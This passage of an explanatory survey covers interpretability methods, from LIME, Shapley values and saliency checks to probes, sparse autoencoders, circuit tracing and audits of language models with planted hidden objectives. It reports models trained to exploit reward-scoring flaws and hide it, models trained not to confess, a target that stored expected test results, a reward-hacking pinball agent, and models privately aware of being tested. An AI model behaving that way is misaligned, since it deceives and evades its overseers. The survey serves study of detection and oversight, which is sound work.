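where $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of each copy. It also limits how many parts $g$ may use, so that people can take in the result.

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a husky in the snow as a wolf. The outputs below are invented, for a photograph divided into just two parts.

| Parts visible | Model's probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|
| Animal and snow | 0.90 |
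| Snow only | 0.85 |
| Animal only | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

The simple model $g = 0.10 + 0.05 \times \text{animal} + 0.75 \times \text{snow}$ fits all four results exactly. Snow has 15 times the weight of the animal, so the classifier has mostly learned to recognize snow.

Real photographs have many more parts, and the fit is rarely exact. To check whether LIME finds the right parts, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to text classifiers so simple that they already knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words on average. It works less well when a decision doesn't depend on any particular part. For example, if a model calls a photograph "retro" because the whole picture is brown, no single patch explains the decision.

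### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In machine learning, the members are the features of an input and the earnings are the model's prediction. A feature's value is the average amount it adds to the prediction over every order in which the features could be revealed:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

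Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, $S$ is a set of features that does not include feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known.

Suppose the bank in the earlier mortgage case uses a model to estimate an applicant's risk of not repaying. The model's estimate is 10 percent with no information about the applicant, 14 percent given only income, 20 percent given only a former address, and 30 percent given both.

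| Order | Added by income | Added by address |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 points | 16 points |
| Address first | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 points | 13 points |

The two values add up to 20 points, exactly the difference between this applicant's risk and the starting estimate. The former address accounts for most of the difference, so the bank can investigate its influence.

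With 46 features there are about 70 trillion combinations, so in practice programs estimate the values. SHAP, a common technique according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is based on this idea. The programs also need a way to handle unknown features. They often fill them in with data from other people, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work history.

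Neither method shows why a feature predicts the outcome. The bank excluded race from its model's inputs, so a list of the model's features cannot include race, even if the former address is a proxy for it.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a fault. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

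Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that labelled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right. The classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

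| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the test was easy in some ways. Snow is easy to see and name, and the two mistakes were strong clues that it mattered. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students might have worked out the role of snow just by looking again.

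### A tag on the horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They examined two image classifiers, a deep network and one using an older method called Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses very well.

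Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from a model's output, dividing it among the parts of the model that contributed to it until every pixel has a score. People can view the scores as a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

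Lapuschkin and colleagues then altered the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the deep network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the problem.

The deep network also had a fault, which people had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups, so a person can look at one group at a time. One group showed that the network was recognizing airplanes partly by the borders of the image. The software that prepared the photographs had added padding to make them square, and around airplanes this padding was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's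 output.

The same approach can reveal reward hacking. An agent that played a pinball video game scored better than people, but its heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, which a real pinball machine would have stopped.

### Hospital marks on X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published several models that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way and examined what they had learned.

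In the training data, the 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific articles and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their models on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the models lost half of their predictive performance.

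They looked for the reason using saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an input. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the small letters marking the left or right side of the body. The letters' style differed between the sources.

To test whether the highlighted letters affected the model's decisions, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For comparison, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the letters divided the model's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the first X-ray and multiplied them by about a million for the second. None of the random swaps had as large an effect on the first X-ray, and only four did on the second.

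Models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere, although the researchers had expected them to do better because all of that data came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem.

Testing a model at another hospital is a good precaution, but it can miss a shortcut that exists there too. For example, patients' positions differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. A model could use that difference to score well at a new hospital without recognizing the disease.

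The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that DeGrave thought few or no doctors were using such models to treat patients. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it only for research. Janizek added that a system can appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that its problems become clear only after someone looks at many.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

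A saliency map can look convincing even when it depends little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two simple tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In the first test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a useful explanation should change completely. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Its explanations should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels, because it has learned nothing about what the pictures show.

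Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps hardly changed when random values replaced the model's weights. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. People may find such maps convincing because the outline of a bird seems like a sensible thing for a bird classifier to use.

Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. Its maps still showed the bird after several layers were randomized. The signs had changed, so pixels no longer counted for or against the answer as before, but someone could easily miss this at a glance.

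DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of Integrated Gradients on their X-rays. Their maps alone would therefore be fairly weak evidence, but the experiment with swapped letters makes their case convincing.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes later work arguing that the results of these tests depend on the images used. A picture of a single bird, for example, may give a map little else to highlight. The researchers instead combined several objects in one image, so that maps for different answers should highlight different places, and Guided Backprop passed this version of the test. Developers should therefore run the tests on their own model and images. Even then, passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and the explanation may still highlight the wrong things.

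### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers who found the horse tag and the X-ray letters could recognize a problem once they saw it highlighted. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when people do not know what to look for.

The researchers planted faults in models that estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in knees or identified dog breeds. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of all children below the age of puberty. Other models learned from images with stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they added the signal to images from other classes and counted how often the model's answer changed to the class linked with it. They called a model "spurious" if this happened more than 85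 percent of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10 percent of the time for every signal.

Saliency maps usually highlighted a tag or stripes in an image when the model relied on them, but they worked poorly when the model relied on a blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag when a normal model did not use it, which could lead a developer to look for a fault that did not exist.

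A bigger problem arises when a developer looks only at images without the signal, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that spurious and normal models produced for such images and concluded that they gave no reliable warning. Their results support this less clearly, because for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers describe as weak. The maps did differ, but a developer with only one model would have nothing to compare them with.

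The user study is easier to interpret. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
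|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the spurious model, but people who had not been warned did not clearly reject it. The influential training images lowered ratings of the normal model as much as those of the spurious one, so they seem to have caused general doubt. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV rejected the spurious model. TCAV measures how much a model relies on concepts that the user chooses, so it can measure reliance on stripes only if someone thinks to test for them.

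This seems to conflict with the husky study, where nearly all the students found the fault. But those students saw snow in the photographs and two mistakes that the snow explained. A developer checking a real model may have neither clue. There is some disagreement about how general the result is. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) evaluates explanations in a different way, and its subtitle suggests that some "may be effective" for finding unknown spurious correlations.

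Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which they thought would increase trust in the network by showing that the mistake was reasonable. That trust may be justified for guitars, but it could also lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis because the highlighted area looks plausible.

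Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example of how little such a highlight may mean. Two maps highlighting parts of the same dog photograph look almost identical, although one is supposed to explain the answer "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer, so readers do not see that the map for an absurd answer would look equally sensible. Developers can easily check for this by also generating explanations for answers they know are wrong.

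### Models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should build readable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain models nobody can read. The most famous example supporting this comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

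Neural networks were the most accurate at predicting pneumonia patients' risk of dying, but another method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home on the basis of this rule would have put them in danger.

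The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), returned to the data with a more flexible kind of readable model. It predicts the probability of death $p$ from

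$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each $f_{ij}$ shows the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a colored chart. The pneumonia model had 56 of these terms.

The asthma pattern appeared again, and this time doctors could correct it by deleting or redrawing one term. Suppose a patient's terms add up to −2.2, including −0.5 for asthma, which means a 10 percent risk. Deleting the asthma term raises the total to −1.7 and the risk to about 15 percent. This removes the misleading reduction in risk, but it does not show what the patient's risk would be without intensive care, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without it.

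The model also predicted lower risks for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The 1990s project had missed these patterns. Caruana believes the old neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern, according to the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

More accurate testing would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care and a model scored better if it predicted that they would survive. In his slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under normal care. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

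### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the model, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead. When an explanation is right 90 percent of the time, users do not know which cases it gets wrong.

Even an explanation that predicts a model's output well can give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model based on race can partly imitate one based on them. COMPAS could still be unfair, because a program can harm one group more than another without using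 race, as in the mortgage example. But someone trying to fix it needs to know which features it uses.

Complicated models also leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter 1 percent of them wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73 percent. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does.

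### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data has meaningful features such as age or income. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to such models, and in medicine it can also harm patients. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 percent. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of method did.

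Caruana and colleagues' results support her. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than for one who did not.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Readable curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
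| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The comparison did not include a neural network, although neural networks had been the most accurate models in the 1990s.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) agrees that complicated models are not always more accurate, but argues that when extra accuracy does require complexity, the model becomes harder to read. Larger comparisons suggest that extra accuracy requires complexity fairly often. *TabArena* (2025) uses Elo ratings, as in chess, to rank methods for data arranged in tables. The best version of EBM, a modern relative of Caruana's model, was rated 1292, while the top method was rated 1569. On the usual Elo scale, EBM would beat the top method on only about 17 percent of datasets. Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so some of EBM's losses may have been small.

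The performance gap between readable and unreadable models depends on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models by F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, the best unreadable model scored 0.815 and a decision tree 0.787. On another, the scores were 0.638 and 0.448. The paper's own readable neural network scored 0.634 on the second dataset, so some of these gaps can be closed by a better model that is still readable.

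*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two more studies. One found a limited loss of accuracy across 16 tasks in drug research, and the other found no direct trade-off in public policy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) compares 16 kinds of readable model and notes that there is still little guidance on which ones work best for which data. A developer should therefore train a good readable model and measure its accuracy before assuming that it will be less accurate.

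A model can also be readable in principle but too complicated for anyone to check. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms, so they presented only the six most important ones for each of three patients. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that charts showing how pairs of features affect a prediction are often too irregular for experts to compare with what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each chart to a simple smooth shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard models that don't use pairs of features, and nearly as accurate as those that do.

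People may also overlook mistakes in a simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

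A short list of rules is rarely a realistic alternative for photographs and ordinary language. Rudin thinks developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy. Researchers who study large language models mostly look for meaningful features inside a trained network instead.

### From a suspicion to a repair

An explanation is most useful as the start of an investigation. Developers should first look for something suspicious, such as a highlighted tag or a curve that contradicts medical knowledge. They should examine many explanations, including those for correct answers, and ask subject experts to help.

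Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each detect one irrelevant property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists put together, but not in three datasets prepared by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free tool that checks large collections of X-rays and suggests which ones people should review.

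The second step is to confirm the suspicion by changing only the suspected feature. Suppose a developer adds a hospital tag to 200 X-rays of adults' hands and the model changes 180 of its answers to "child". The developer should also test unrelated marks of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did, because a model might react to any strange object in the picture.

The right repair depends on the cause. Developers can crop out a tag or delete a misleading term from a readable model. But Janizek explains that when every positive example comes from one source and every negative example from another, statistical corrections can't separate the disease from the source. The developer then needs new data that includes patients with and without the disease from the same hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues also suggest changing the task, for example by training a model to grade the visible signs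 of disease instead of giving a yes or no answer.

Finally, the developer has to test the repaired model on data from a new source and repeat the experiment that confirmed the fault, because the old test can be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was 94 percent accurate in testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the messages' headers. The table compares it with a version trained after researchers had removed many of these words.

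| Classifier | Original test | New websites on the same subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned data | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the original test would have rejected the repair.

People without training in machine learning could make similar repairs. Ribeiro and colleagues showed them explanations of the original classifier's decisions and asked which words it should ignore, then retrained it and showed the new explanations to other people. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifiers were much more accurate on the new websites. Repeating the process matters because a model that loses one shortcut may start to rely on another.

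## Reading the internal workings and written reasoning of language models

LIME and Shapley values explain a decision in terms of its inputs, such as a patch of snow or a former address. Developers of large language models often have different questions, such as whether a model detects that a request is harmful, or that the model itself is cheating or being tested. They look for answers in the model's internal activity and in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act.

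A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Many of the additions come from neurons, small units that respond to some pattern and add a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly they respond. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with the weights can record all these numbers, but a large model produces hundreds of thousands of them per token, all unlabeled.

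### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and estimates whether some property is present. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without the property, such as harmful and harmless requests, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight for each number in the activation. For an activation $h$, the probe's estimate is

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

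where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and the fitted values are $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Then $w \cdot h + b = 2$, and the probe gives an 88 percent chance that the request is harmful.

A correct estimate shows that the activation contains information about harm, but the model may not be using that information. To find out, researchers intervene. They can remove everything the probe responds to:

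$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

In the example, this gives $h' = (0.8, 1.6)$. The change makes $w \cdot h'$ zero for this request and any other. If the model refused the request before the change and now complies, its refusal depended on what the researchers removed. If it still refuses, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or the probe may have learned something that merely accompanies harmful requests. Researchers can also add a multiple of $w$ to push the model's behavior in one direction, which they call steering.

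Probes work surprisingly well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 4,046 examples to train probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The probes were nearly perfect even on 3,850 test examples from other sources. Some of these test requests came with jailbreaks (text meant to defeat a model's refusals) of kinds absent from the training data. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

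Probes also need little extra computation, because they use activations the model has already produced. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect when models with a planted "backdoor" were about to behave dangerously, after the models had seemed safe in training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that the technique was really boring but that he had become "a big convert" to it.

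The drawback is that researchers must first choose the property and find examples of it, so a probe for harmful requests does not help them find a fault that nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to avoid having to choose in advance. A model seems to know far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a model stores concepts as overlapping patterns across many numbers, so that no single number has a clear meaning. An SAE is a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns:

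$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Here $f$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and $\hat{h}$ is the activation rebuilt from those features. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

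An SAE can merge two of a model's concepts into one feature. Suppose the activation is $(3, 3)$ and the dictionary contains the patterns $(1, 0)$ for "toy", $(0, 1)$ for "dog" and $(0.71, 0.71)$ for "toy dog". The SAE can rebuild the activation from 3 units each of "toy" and "dog", for a total of 6, or from about 4.2 units of "toy dog". Both are accurate, but the penalty favors "toy dog" because its total is lower. The model might have a separate concept of toy dogs, or it might be combining two concepts that the SAE has merged. Nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check against, which Smith and colleagues see as a basic difficulty in judging SAEs.

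Researchers can partly check a feature's label by changing the feature's value and observing how the model behaves. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in one of its models that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. This was good evidence that the label was roughly right, but it did not show that SAEs were the best tool for any practical task.

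Smith and colleagues tested that by detecting harmful requests from SAE features instead of raw activations. A single feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse when given the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ in place of $h$, so the SAE seemed to have lost information about harm.

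SAE features did make it easy for the DeepMind team to notice small formatting differences, such as a bracket at the end, between the harmful and harmless training examples, which came from different collections. The team removed these differences before comparing the methods, and pointed out that this may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have relied on them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler methods, including when looking for spurious correlations. The DeepMind team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling failures.

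A newer method, presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both copies get a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not mention it. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

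### Circuit tracing

Probes and SAEs describe what a model represents at one point. They do not show how it gets from a question to an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, describes circuits as parts of a model that carry out specific functions. In 2025, Anthropic published a method of tracing them in *Circuit Tracing*. It works on one prompt at a time:

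1. Train a set of features that imitates what the model's neurons do. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds its own input, this set predicts the neurons' output.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one. In the simplest case this is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection, so a feature with a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2.
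4. Remove the features and connections that barely affect the answer, and draw the rest as a diagram.
5. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step and not just a memorized link from Dallas to Austin.

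Anthropic's researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each diagram applies to only one prompt. A developer would rather read the connections once and know what the model does on every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this is difficult because features share the same limited space, so two of them can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens. Someone reading the weights would see links that look important but have no function. Turner and colleagues are still using a one-layer model to study how to tell such connections apart from useful ones.

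### Looking for faults that someone planted

Researchers can test whether these methods help by planting a fault in a model and asking people who do not know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model invented documents describing flaws in the program that scores AI answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide this. The model learned to pursue high scores more generally, and also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

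Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the objective. The result is a good argument for giving auditors more access, but it does not show how much looking inside the model helped, because the successful teams could also read training data that described the flaws in plain English, and only one team worked without either the weights or the data.

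People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some copies flattered users, some subtly favored Russia's interests, and some gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but behaved normally with everyone else. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, making one model for each combination, or 56 in total.

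The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the audit as a success if at least one guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with varied openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
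| Making the target write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries and records of conversations from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no knowledge of the model's internal activity. Without the helper model, these tools were no better than chat alone. The auditor often did not use the tools, or used them badly. For example, when it could choose the first words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would have used anyway.

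Tools based on internal activity helped in the easiest cases, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With an SAE, the auditor found a model that was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 using each of two text-based tools. But the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession.

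Some evidence was relevant but did not lead the auditor to the answer. For example, one target cheated on impossible programming tasks by storing the expected test results. The SAE highlighted features about the format of programming contests, and the auditor responded by asking general coding questions. Steering targets toward honesty was misleading because it often made them admit to faults they did not have.

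These results probably understate what a stronger auditor could do with the same tools. But the test was easier than a real audit in other ways. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was right, and faults planted by brief additional training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against testing tools on only one kind of target. On the hardest group of models, the auditor did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

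### How much reliability to expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argued that developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but that if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. Many people also argue that a deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but that faking its internal activity seems much harder.

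Nanda used to find this argument convincing. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argues that its proponents hold behavioral tests to a much higher standard than interpretability. Current methods of reading a model make errors even when the model is not trying to hide anything. Proving that a model is not deceptive is even harder, because researchers may have missed the relevant part. He doubts that either approach will be highly reliable against an AI much smarter than people, though he is unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

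One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they cover. In a different reply, more favorable to interpretability, a reader argued that companies put much more effort into making their models sound friendly than researchers put into the models they use for experiments. Tests that rely on a model's words may therefore work better in experiments like AuditBench than on real products, where internal evidence could be relatively more useful.

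Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth having as one of several imperfect safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 20 percent of bad actions, and a probe misses 30 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6$ percent of bad actions get past both. If the probe fails on all the cases the other monitor misses, it adds nothing. So a mediocre probe can be more valuable than a second, better text monitor that makes the same mistakes as the first.

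Nanda's team therefore moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested as one of the examples that influenced him. Researchers can steer a model to be less aware that it is being tested even if they don't understand most of what else happens inside it.

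Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favors work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model does not put into words. Lindsey presents the change as a response to greater need. Investigations of the 2026 incidents in which models attacked real computer systems often depended on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

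### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because interpreting single neurons seemed hopeless. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found a clear explanation for only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in a language model, even by their most generous measure.

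Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and other researchers misread this evidence. He retrained InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to understand, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the new version were. Counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about another 7 percent have two related jobs.

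He thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things acquired those responses step by step. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The 90 percent figure is preliminary, as he acknowledges, and depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

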